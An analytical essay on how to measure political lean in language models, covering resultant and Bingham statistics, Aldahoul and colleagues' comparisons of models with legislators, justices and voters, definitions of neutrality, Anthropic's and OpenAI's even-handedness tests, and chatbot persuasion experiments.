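Suppose three models each take a position on 100 topics, plotted on a map whose axes run from −10 to 10. The first model's positions are 8 points right of centre on half the topics and 8 points left of centre on the other half. The second model's positions are also 8 points from the centre, but their directions are spaced evenly around the circle, 3.6° apart. The third model's positions have the same directions as the second's but are only 0.4 points from the centre, so they are all nearly neutral.

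| Model | R̄ | Bingham statistic | Average strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split between 0° and 180° | 0 | 200 | 8 |
| Evenly scattered, strong stances | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Evenly scattered, weak stances | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

R̄ is the same for all three models. The Bingham test, in which opposite ends don't cancel, picks out the first one, since its statistic is 200 and uniform directions would average 2. But no test of directions can separate the other two, because scaling every arrow to length 1 makes them identical. (Real answers would not be spaced so evenly. If the directions were random, both models would typically have an R̄ of about 0.1 and a Bingham statistic of about 2.)

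R̄ therefore needs a measure of strength beside it, such as the average distance from the centre before scaling. Squared distances are also useful, because they split into two parts:

average squared strength = (length of the average position)² + spread around the average position.

The average position is the centre of the map for all three models, so the spread equals the squared strength. Both are 64 for the first two models and 0.16 for the third.

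Measuring strength on single answers can mislead. Gemma 3 1B's answers to the Political Compass, for example, were mostly strong, but they averaged to the centre because they depended little on the propositions. A study can separate such models from those with real but opposed stances by averaging each topic's answers over all the formats before measuring strength.

| Cause | Share of questions answered | Strength of single answers | Strength of topic averages | Bingham statistic |
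|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Low | Varies | Varies | Unreliable |
| Weak stances | High | Low | Low | Near its expected value |
| Scattered strong stances | High | High | High | Near its expected value |
| Opposed strong stances | High | High | High | Far above it |
| Answer format | High | Can be high | Near zero | Uninformative |

The Bingham statistic can still miss opposed stances that are balanced on both axes, so it helps to check each axis separately too. The statistic's expected value should come from random answers to the same questionnaire.

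### Refusals and option order in practice

Aldahoul and colleagues provide the best data for telling these causes apart. Their 2025 study covered 31 models, and their 2026 revision covered 43. In their main survey prompt, they told each model to pretend to be a US voter and to support or oppose each of 46 policies in one word.

They also tried other wordings. With three alternative prompts that kept the role of a voter, the models gave usable answers to 87% of the items on average. This fell to 81% without the instruction to pretend and to 74% when the prompt asked for an answer as a language model. The models differed widely. GPT-4o answered 98% of the items with or without the role. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 87% in the role of a voter but only one of the 46 items without it, and two other Gemini models answered none under any of these wordings.

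A study that counted refusals as zero could therefore find a lean in Gemini 2.5 Pro with one prompt and almost none with another. The prompt with the higher answer rate isn't necessarily better, because a model told to play a voter may give answers that fit the role.

Option order can matter just as much. The 2025 version reports how well each model's answers agreed across repeated runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.88 on the 2022 survey questions when the options stayed in the same order, but −0.01 when the researchers shuffled them, so its answers depended on the order. The same version ranked it among the two most conservative models on the survey, which may well be an accident of how the options were arranged. In the revision, Aldahoul and colleagues left it out of their issue-by-issue results, along with three other models that refused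 too often, were unstable or followed the option order.

The clearest example is the base version of Mistral Nemo, which always chose the first option. (A base model has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.) Its answers cancel and average exactly zero when the options appear in both orders equally often. If the options appear in only one order, its lean depends entirely on which side the researcher listed first.

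### Models among legislators, justices and voters

The study, whose title in 2025 began *Large Language Models are often politically extreme*, argued in its abstract that the models' small overall preference was the net result of extreme views on different topics that offset each other. This would be the fourth cause on the list. The evidence came from placing models on the same scales as three groups of people.

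To compare models with legislators, the 2025 version used 495 bills from the 118th Congress and the votes of 551 members. Each model had to vote as a member of the House of Representatives. A standard method then placed members and models on a map, with those who often voted alike close together. Most models fell between the two parties on the main left–right dimension. On a second dimension, usually interpreted as civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86% of congressional Democrats.

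The models ruled on 59 Supreme Court cases from the 2024 term, and most models fell between the liberal and conservative justices. But when compared with 60,000 respondents to the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, most models were closest to people who call themselves strong Democrats, and even the most conservative models were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

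A model can end up in the middle of the congressional map without holding moderate views or a mix of opposing ones. If it can't tell which party favours a bill, its votes will match each party's some of the time, and the method will place it between them. Aldahoul and colleagues say that the liberal and conservative sides are rarely obvious from the text of bills and cases. The Supreme Court results also suggest that models have this difficulty. Many of the court's decisions are unanimous, and on those cases the models often disagreed with both the liberal and conservative justices. Such a vote can't count for either side, so it looks more like a misjudged case than an extreme view.

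### Why the variance adds nothing

Aldahoul and colleagues measure inconsistency as the variance of a model's survey answers, coded as +1 for conservative and −1 for liberal. They take a high variance as a sign of mixed views. The variance averages 0.60 across the 43 models, compared with 0.61 for strong partisans and 0.79 for the median voter.

The variance of any set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The squares of +1 and −1 are both 1, so

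variance = 1 − (average answer)².

The variance therefore measures the size of the lean on another scale. A variance of 0.60 means that the mean answer is 0.63 away from zero, so about 82% of the answers are on one side. For the median voter, whose variance is 0.79, the share is about 73%. When a person's or model's answers average near zero, the variance is always near 1, whether the cause is strong opposing views, centrist views or random answers.

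A comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions shows the identity at work. The published percentages imply the following counts.

| Model | Conservative answers | Average answer | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3, base | 17 of 41 | −0.17 | 0.97 |
| Falcon 3, instruction-tuned | 9 of 42 | −0.57 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 12 of 46 | −0.48 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 8 of 46 | −0.65 | 0.57 |
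| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 21 of 45 | −0.07 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 9 of 46 | −0.61 | 0.63 |

In every row, the variance is 1 minus the square of the average. All three models gave a larger share of liberal answers after instruction tuning, so they also became more "consistent". This is an exploratory result from three pairs. The nearly even split of Qwen's base version could reflect mixed opinions or a habit like Mistral Nemo's. If Qwen's base version always chose "support", its score would be the share of items on which support is the conservative answer.

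The same arithmetic applies to the votes on bills and cases. In the revision, each model's vote counts as +1 if it matches the position of most Republicans and −1 if it matches that of most Democrats. The median variance is 0.66 for bills, which corresponds to a 79–21 split, and 0.99 for court cases, which corresponds to 55–45. Aldahoul and colleagues describe the models as essentially split 50–50 on both, which is about right for the cases but not for the bills.

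The second measure of inconsistency has a similar limitation. It comes from a statistical model that estimates each respondent's position on a left–right scale, with a margin of error. This type of model uses the answers only through a weighted sum, in which some questions count more than others. For respondents who answered the same questions, this sum determines both the position and the margin of error, so two respondents with the same estimated position will normally have the same margin of error, even if one is a centrist and the other holds extreme views from both the left and the right.

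Graded answers would make the variance informative. On a scale from −2 to 2, a model that is neutral on everything and one that splits its answers evenly between the two ends both average 0, but the first has a variance of 0 and the second a variance of 4.

### Positions on single issues

The issue-by-issue results in the revision are a better test of the claim about offsetting extremes. The revision scores the models on each issue, with 0 for the average strong Democrat and 1 for the average strong Republican. The table shows four rows from the 2022 survey and adds a simple average over the eight issues.

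| Issue | Median voter | GPT-4o | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Phi 3.5 MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | −0.02 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | 0.37 | −0.65 |
| Police | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.44 | 1.45 |
| Spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.02 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
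| Average | 0.30 | −0.22 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Phi 3.5 MoE, a Microsoft model, have averages almost the same as the median voter's because their left and right leanings on different issues cancel. Phi 3.5 MoE, for example, is to the left of strong Democrats on climate and well to the right of strong Republicans on policing. GPT-4o is at or to the left of the average strong Democrat on every issue, so it has almost no right leanings to cancel its left ones.

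Most models are closer to GPT-4o's pattern. Across the 2022 and 2024 surveys, about half of all issue positions are to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3% are to the right of the average strong Republican. In 2022, 12 of 312 positions were to the right of that Republican average. They came from 10 of the 39 models and concerned only gun control, abortion, policing and immigration.

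More models have mixed leanings under a looser standard. Of the 39 models, 26 were closer to the strong Republicans of 2022 than to the strong Democrats on at least one issue. But these positions were only 12% of the total, too few to balance the rest. No model's eight scores average more than 0.34, so none is halfway between the parties. If the centre is the median voter instead, four models average within 0.05 of it (the two in the table, plus Claude 4.5 Haiku and Falcon 3), and the other 35 lean left. Strong cancellation across issues does happen, but it explains a near-zero average for only a few models, and only when the median voter is the centre.

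The scores are also coarse, because each issue has only four to eight questions with two possible answers. Immigration has four, and most models score 0.00, 0.50 or 0.94 on it, so one changed answer can apparently move a model almost half the distance between the parties. Missing answers may distort the scores too. GLM 5 Turbo has the widest spread of any model, from −1.23 on spending to 1.92 on immigration, but it gave usable answers to only 19% of the items when the researchers reworded the voter prompt.

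A position to the left of strong Democrats isn't necessarily radical either. On healthcare, 32 of the 39 models have the same score, −0.21, presumably because they gave the liberal answer to every question. The average strong Democrat occasionally gives a conservative answer, so any model that never does will score below 0, even if the policies are mild.

### Ordinary conversations

Survey questions that allow only "support" or "oppose" cannot record a weak stance. Aldahoul and colleagues also studied 1,019 political conversations that people in the United States had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They put each user's opening question to five newer models. Three other language models labelled every answer liberal, conservative or neutral, and the study used the majority label. The results cover the 883 conversations for which all three gave valid labels.

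The study reports a net lean, which is the percentage of liberal answers minus the percentage of conservative ones. The last two columns below are calculated from the same percentages. The last one is R̄ for the liberal and conservative answers only.

| Model | Net liberal lean (points) | Answers that took a side | R̄ among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 6.3 | 19% | 0.33 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.1 | 34% | 0.21 |
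| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.5 | 21% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.8 | 20% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.0 | 24% | 0.76 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23.5 | 36% | 0.66 |

The original GPT answers and those of Grok 4.1 Fast have nearly the same net lean, but for different reasons. The GPT models rarely took a side. Grok took a side in a third of its answers, but these partly cancelled out because it leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice and economic systems.

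R̄ alone would also be misleading, so we need both columns to describe a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a higher R̄ than Mistral Large 3, but it took a side only about half as often, so a user would see fewer liberal answers from it.

The evidence that opposing leanings cancel in Grok's outputs is weaker than the label totals suggest. About a third of its conservative labels come from prompts about alternate histories involving Nazi Germany, and answers to such prompts are poor evidence of a position on policy. The three judges also agreed only moderately, at 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

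### Are moderate voters centrists?

Political scientists have the same problem with voters. Many give a mixture of liberal and conservative answers that average out near the middle. Researchers disagree about whether these voters want moderate policies or hold strong views, some liberal and some conservative.

Broockman (2016), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that overall ideology scores measure consistency, not moderation. He imagines a legislator with mildly conservative positions on two issues and a voter with an extreme liberal position on one and an extreme conservative position on the other. With yes-or-no questions, the legislator gets the most conservative score possible and the voter scores exactly in the middle.

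A national survey measured extremity directly by offering people seven policy options on each of 12 issues. Option 3 was the typical Democratic position, option 5 was the typical Republican one, and option 4 lay between them. Options 1, 2, 6 and 7 were more extreme than almost anything the parties' members of Congress supported. Most people's answers averaged close to 4 across the issues. But on the typical issue, about 30% chose one of the two most left-wing options, even though almost nobody had an average that far left.

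In another of his examples, five voters each take the liberal side on three of five issues, and on every issue three of the five voters favour the liberal side. A legislator who follows the majority on each issue is liberal on all five and scores further left than every voter. A language model that did the same would look extreme on an ideology scale while agreeing with most people on each question.

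*Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2022) counters that genuine centrists also give mixed answers to yes-or-no questions. Someone who is happy with the current minimum wage will oppose raising it to $20 an hour, a conservative answer, and oppose cutting it to $5, a liberal one. But a centrist's mixed answers should follow a predictable pattern. If we rank three questions by how popular the conservative answer is, a centrist might give that answer only on the one or two questions where it is most popular. Someone who gives it only on the question where it is least popular doesn't fit a single left–right scale.

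Their statistical model uses such patterns to sort people into three types. The first type has a position on a single left–right scale, the second has real opinions that don't fit the scale, and the third answers as if at random. The model needs at least 20 questions per person. Applied to 285,485 survey respondents, it put 73% in the first group, about 20% in the second and 6.5% in the third. Among people with middling scores, more than half usually belonged to the first group. On questions left out of the model, these centrists were much less likely than liberals or conservatives to take positions shared by fewer than 35% of respondents.

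In a 2025 reply under the same title, Broockman and Lauderdale argue that the method finds too many centrists because of how it defines the groups. The first group can include people near any point on the left–right line, but the second allows only one shared pattern of opinion. If the second group contains people who are conservative on economics and liberal on social issues, for example, it excludes those with the opposite combination, and the method places many of them in the middle of the line.

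One test used simulated voters who answered 75 questions in 15 policy areas. A third of the voters had unrelated opinions in each area, so no single scale could describe them, but the method assigned three-quarters of them to the left–right group. It also labeled voters in this third as centrists about twice as often as the other voters, although moderate opinions on individual issues were equally common in every group.

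The simulations are good evidence that the 73% is unreliable, but they don't show that most middling voters hold extreme views. Broockman and Lauderdale base that claim partly on the earlier seven-option survey, in which only 18% of people chose a policy between the two parties' positions on the typical issue. That figure depends on how the options were written. Only one option in seven counted as moderate, so people choosing at random would have picked it 14% of the time. Broockman thinks the scales could be improved and avoids strong claims about the exact distribution of opinion.

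Both sides agree that a mixture of yes-or-no answers is ambiguous. The 46 survey items that Aldahoul and colleagues gave to language models, which come from the same series of surveys that Fowler and colleagues used, are mostly yes-or-no questions. We therefore can't tell from mixed answers to them whether a model is a centrist or holds strong views on opposing sides.

Broockman and Lauderdale recommend two changes: offering a range of policies on each issue, and asking the same people the same questions again later. Repetition makes it possible to split each answer into three parts:

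answer = what overall ideology predicts + a stable departure on that issue + noise.

Language models can be retested without waiting, by rewording the questions and reordering the options. If a model's near-zero average comes from strong opposed stances, the stable departures will remain large across these changes. If it comes from option order or guessing, they will mostly disappear once the answers are averaged over many versions. If the stances are weak, graded answers will stay near the middle in every version. This test is easier to run on language models than on people, because each question can go to a fresh copy of the model with no memory of its earlier answers.

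## Whether a balanced average is impartial

It is tempting to read a resultant near zero as a sign of impartiality. The reasoning has three steps:

1. An impartial model favours no side.
2. A model that favours no side has a resultant of zero.
3. So a model with a resultant of zero is impartial.

Steps 1 and 2 establish only that an impartial model has a resultant of zero. Step 3 is the converse, that a model with a resultant of zero is impartial. This doesn't follow, because refusals, noise and strong opposed stances can also bring a resultant to zero.

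If steps 1 and 2 were true, a resultant clearly above the chance level would at least show that a model isn't impartial. But step 2 is doubtful, because "favour" changes its meaning. Favouring a side means treating it better than its case deserves in step 1, but agreeing with it more often in step 2. A judge who rules for the tenant in 70 of 100 disputes may be impartial if the tenant had the better case in those 70.

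A model that follows the evidence can also have a nonzero average. Suppose a topic set contains 20 disputed factual questions, and research supports the left's claim on 12, the right's on four and neither on the other four. A model that reports this accurately has an average of (12 − 4)/20, or 0.4 to the left. To reach zero, it would have to misreport the evidence on four of the 12 questions where it supports the left, or omit it on eight of them.

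Stray (2025) similarly writes in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that if one side has better facts and arguments, those should persuade people. Stray argues that a chatbot trained never to shift anyone's opinion would have to avoid good arguments, hide information or even lie.

Evidence can justify a lean only on questions of fact. It can show whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, but not how much lost employment is worth accepting for better pay. Anyone can also excuse a lean by asserting that the evidence supports it. Checking that claim requires scoring questions of fact separately from questions of value on each topic.

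### Choosing and weighting the topics

Suppose a model takes the left-wing side on healthcare and climate and the right-wing side on policing and immigration. The table shows its average leaning under three invented sets of weights for the four issues.

| Weights | Healthcare | Climate | Policing | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Number of questions on each issue | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.4 to the left |
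| Importance to voters | 20% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 0.4 to the right |

The model's answers are the same in every row. On a single axis, a model that takes each side at least once can have almost any average, depending on the weights. On a two-axis map, some choice of weights makes the resultant exactly zero unless all the arrows lie strictly on one side of a line through the centre.

Real topic sets have the same problem. The everyday conversations that Aldahoul and colleagues studied include 66 prompts about Nazi alternate histories. Leaving these out would raise Grok's net liberal lean from 7 points to between 9 and 12. In their survey results, the models lean left mainly on issues such as healthcare, spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fall between strong Democrats and strong Republicans, so a questionnaire with more questions on these issues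 would make the same models look more moderate.

No set of weights is obviously correct. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) weights every pair of prompts in its test equally, but suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by public opinion or some other measure of their importance. With such weights, a model's measured lean could change between two elections even if its answers stayed the same. It seems best to fix the topics and weights before seeing the results, and then to report how much the average changes under other reasonable weights.

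### Rival definitions of neutrality

Balance across topics is one of several things that "neutral" could mean. Another is even treatment of both sides within each topic, and a third is approval by people on all sides. To see how these differ, suppose three models write about ten issues:

- The first presents only the left's case on five issues and only the right's on the other five.
- The second presents both sides' best case on every issue and takes no position.
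- The third also presents both cases, then says where the evidence points, which is left on seven issues and right on three.

| Definition | One-sided, alternating | Both cases, no position | Both cases, then the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance across topics | Neutral | Neutral | Leans left |
| Even treatment within each topic | Not neutral | Neutral | Neutral if both sides face the same standard of evidence |
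| Approval by people on all sides | Not neutral | Probably neutral | Depends on whether the losing side feels fairly represented |

Balance across topics is the worst test of impartiality here, because a model that never gives anyone a fair account of an issue passes it, and a model that may always give one fails.

Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes a definition based on approval, which he calls "maximum equal approval". Researchers would show an answer to people on each side of a debate and ask whether it fairly represents their view, among others. The best answer is the one that the same percentage of each side approves, with that percentage as high as possible. If 80% of the left and 20% of the right approve one answer, 45% of each side approve a second, and 15% of each side approve a third, the second answer is the best by this definition.

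The definition is a numerical version of Wikipedia's policy that all the main parties to a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately. It allows an answer to be persuasive and to treat some positions as more correct than others. A model can therefore follow the evidence, as long as people who disagree with its conclusion still find their own case in the answer.

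Stray's wording doesn't settle whether approval must be equal on both sides. If it must, an answer with 45% approval from each side is better than one with 70% from one side and 60% from the other, even though its approval is lower on both sides. Elsewhere he describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which favors the 70–60 answer. The second rule seems better, because strict equality would sometimes make everyone less satisfied.

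The approval rate could also be low. People with strong views tend to see even careful news reports as biased, and Stray suggests that the best answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20% approval from each side. He generated three answers to that question with a small Llama model and picked the one that gave arguments for and against as the probable winner, but didn't survey anyone to check.

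Deciding who counts as a side is a harder problem. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and expects that a test could handle perhaps three to five groups. An answer about the shape of the Earth wouldn't normally need to satisfy people who think it is flat, but he would include their best arguments if the user were one of them. Someone could get a fringe position included by making it seem more widely held than it is, for example by planting texts in the training data.

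Aldahoul and colleagues compare models with legislators, justices and voters, as in a reference-based test, and avoid the term "political bias". In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate and the truth, so political bias would be a deviation from true neutrality. They argue that no one has defined neutrality well enough to measure that deviation.

The argument works against claims that a model is biased in some absolute sense, but it doesn't rule out testing a model against an explicit definition, such as Stray's. The study itself also depends on a working idea of neutrality, because its judges had to decide which answers were neutral and its experiment included a chatbot told to present both sides.

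Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* likewise finds no widely accepted definition of neutrality across disciplines. Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes. One quiz included a request to rate the Democrats and the Republicans from 0 to 100, and nearly every chatbot either gave both parties 50 or didn't answer. Yet the mainstream chatbots mostly still leaned left on policy questions, so equal scores for the parties didn't mean balanced positions on the issues.

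### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests for even treatment within each topic. Its test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair approach the same subject from opposing sides, in tasks such as writing a persuasive essay, evaluating evidence or telling a funny story. Another language model then scores the answers in three ways:

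- **Even-handedness** is whether both requests get help of similar depth, quality and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly.
- **Opposing perspectives** is whether an answer acknowledges the other side's arguments.
- **Refusals** are answers that decline the request.

In November 2025, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic considers the top four about equal.

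Anthropic still uses the test. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before a conversation), up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was more even-handed than Mythos 5 when asked for humorous political stories or for arguments to convince the user.

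Even-handedness scores don't measure a lean, because a model can evidently help both sides equally well and still choose left-wing answers when it has to pick one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest even-handedness score in Anthropic's comparison, but Sakhawat and colleagues found it deep in the libertarian left of the Political Compass.

The score also doesn't show which side the failures favour. If 95% means that 95% of the pairs pass, about 68 of the 1,350 fail, and those failures could all favour the same side or split evenly. Counting each failure as +1 or −1 according to which side got better help would distinguish these cases. If 45 of the 68 favoured the left, for example, their R̄ would be 0.32 and a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.01, although the nine pairs on each topic aren't really independent.

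The result depends heavily on what the grading model counts as even-handed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders agreed on 85% in a similar test. But in a smaller sample, covered in Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models differed most when grading Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do the task.

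OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts. For each of 100 topics there are five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. A grading model gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased, after checking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
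- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and reports that the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions showed little bias. Charged questions produced more bias, especially liberal ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show signs of political bias. The share is low partly because it includes answers to all kinds of requests, and few users ask politically slanted questions.

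Both companies have to decide which questions are open before they can require balance. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. People who disagree about whether a question is settled will therefore disagree about whether a one-sided answer is biased.

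Brookings criticises the companies' tests as opaque and possibly open to gaming, and calls for a shared standard that outsiders can check. The criticism about opacity applies more to OpenAI's test, because Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions.

### Pushes that depend on the user

OpenAI checks whether a chatbot amplifies the user's slant, a kind of partiality that may not show up in an average at all. If a chatbot pushes left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right by the same amount, its average push is zero. The average is also zero if the chatbot draws both groups towards the centre by the same amount.

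In March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argued that chatbots draw users away from extreme political positions. His article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, used policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, according to the excerpt and summary in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that each chatbot discussed 61 topics several times with simulated users. Half of these users had no stated politics, and the other half had profiles based on the beliefs of real Americans. Hvylya also reports that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged users towards the centre-left and Grok towards the centre-right, but all of them moved users on both the left and the right away from the extremes.

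No real person changed their mind in this analysis. According to a critique in UnHerd, Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as 80% of the original opinion plus 20% of the chatbot's answer. The push is then

push = 0.2 × (chatbot's position − user's position).

Suppose a chatbot at −2 on a left–right scale from −10 to 10 moves each user a fifth of the way towards its own position. It will move a user at −8 to the right by 1.2 points and a user at 4 to the left by 1.2 points, so the average push is zero even though the chatbot is left of centre. The average is zero whenever the chatbot's position matches the average position of its users.

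The formula also guarantees that a chatbot near the middle will move both extremes toward the middle. The analysis can show that the chatbots' answers were less extreme than the views of hardline users. UnHerd objects that the 20% weight comes from research on models told to persuade people, and that the analysis doesn't account for chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. The second objection seems too strong, because Hvylya quotes Burn-Murdoch as saying that the moderating pattern held even when the chatbots had information about a user's leanings.

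A study of real users could separate a common push from one that depends on the user by fitting a line:

push = a + b × user's position.

Here a is the push on a user at the centre, and b is negative if the chatbot draws users together and positive if it drives them apart. In the example above, a is −0.4 and b is −0.2. An impartial chatbot could have a negative b, since good arguments might moderate some users. But a negative b doesn't prove impartiality, because moving everyone towards the centre favours centrists.

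### Does a lean change people's minds?

Aldahoul and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 1,523 US participants. Each participant considered one policy proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before saying whether they supported a proposal, most had a three-minute conversation about it with a chatbot.

Because a model's overall lean can differ from its lean on a single issue, the researchers chose models whose survey answers on that issue were among the most liberal or most conservative. In the natural condition, they told the model only to stay on topic and behave naturally. In the steered condition, they told it to argue for one side. Other participants either talked to a chatbot that presented both sides or had no conversation.

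| Comparison | Shift towards the model's side, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Natural and steered conversations pooled | 3.5 |
| Natural conversations alone | −0.2 |
| Steered compared with natural conversations | 10.6 |

The pooled figure comes entirely from the steered conversations, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. It also measures movement towards whichever side the model argued for. Steering to the right multiplied the odds of a conservative answer by 2.16, and steering to the left multiplied them by 0.65. Averaging these two effects without allowing for their direction would give a factor of only about 1.2 and hide most of the persuasion.

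The result for natural conversations rules out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. That threshold was fairly high, roughly 4 points if we convert it in the same proportion as the study's other results, but the margin of error still allows an effect of about 1.5 points. In the research Aldahoul and colleagues use for comparison, the average campaign advertisement moved vote choice by 0.8 to 2.3 points, so a natural conversation could have about as much effect as an average advertisement.

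The models may also have barely expressed their leans in natural conversation. Only 50% of those conversations ended on the side indicated by the model's survey answers, compared with 60% of steered conversations. The experiment is therefore better evidence that leans in one-word survey answers don't carry over into short chats than that leans expressed in a chat have no effect.

Stray describes an earlier experiment that did find an effect without an instruction to persuade. In this 2024 study by Yujin Potter and colleagues, conversations with several models moved people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two points. The models had instructions to include their "own subjective thoughts", which may explain the difference. Stray doesn't treat the shift as bias in itself, because it could have come from good arguments or from leaving out important information.

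In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, the chatbot that presented both sides had no detectable effect on opinions. Whether it was neutral by Stray's definition depends on whether people on both sides thought it had represented them fairly. The experiment didn't measure this, since participants said only whether they supported each proposal.
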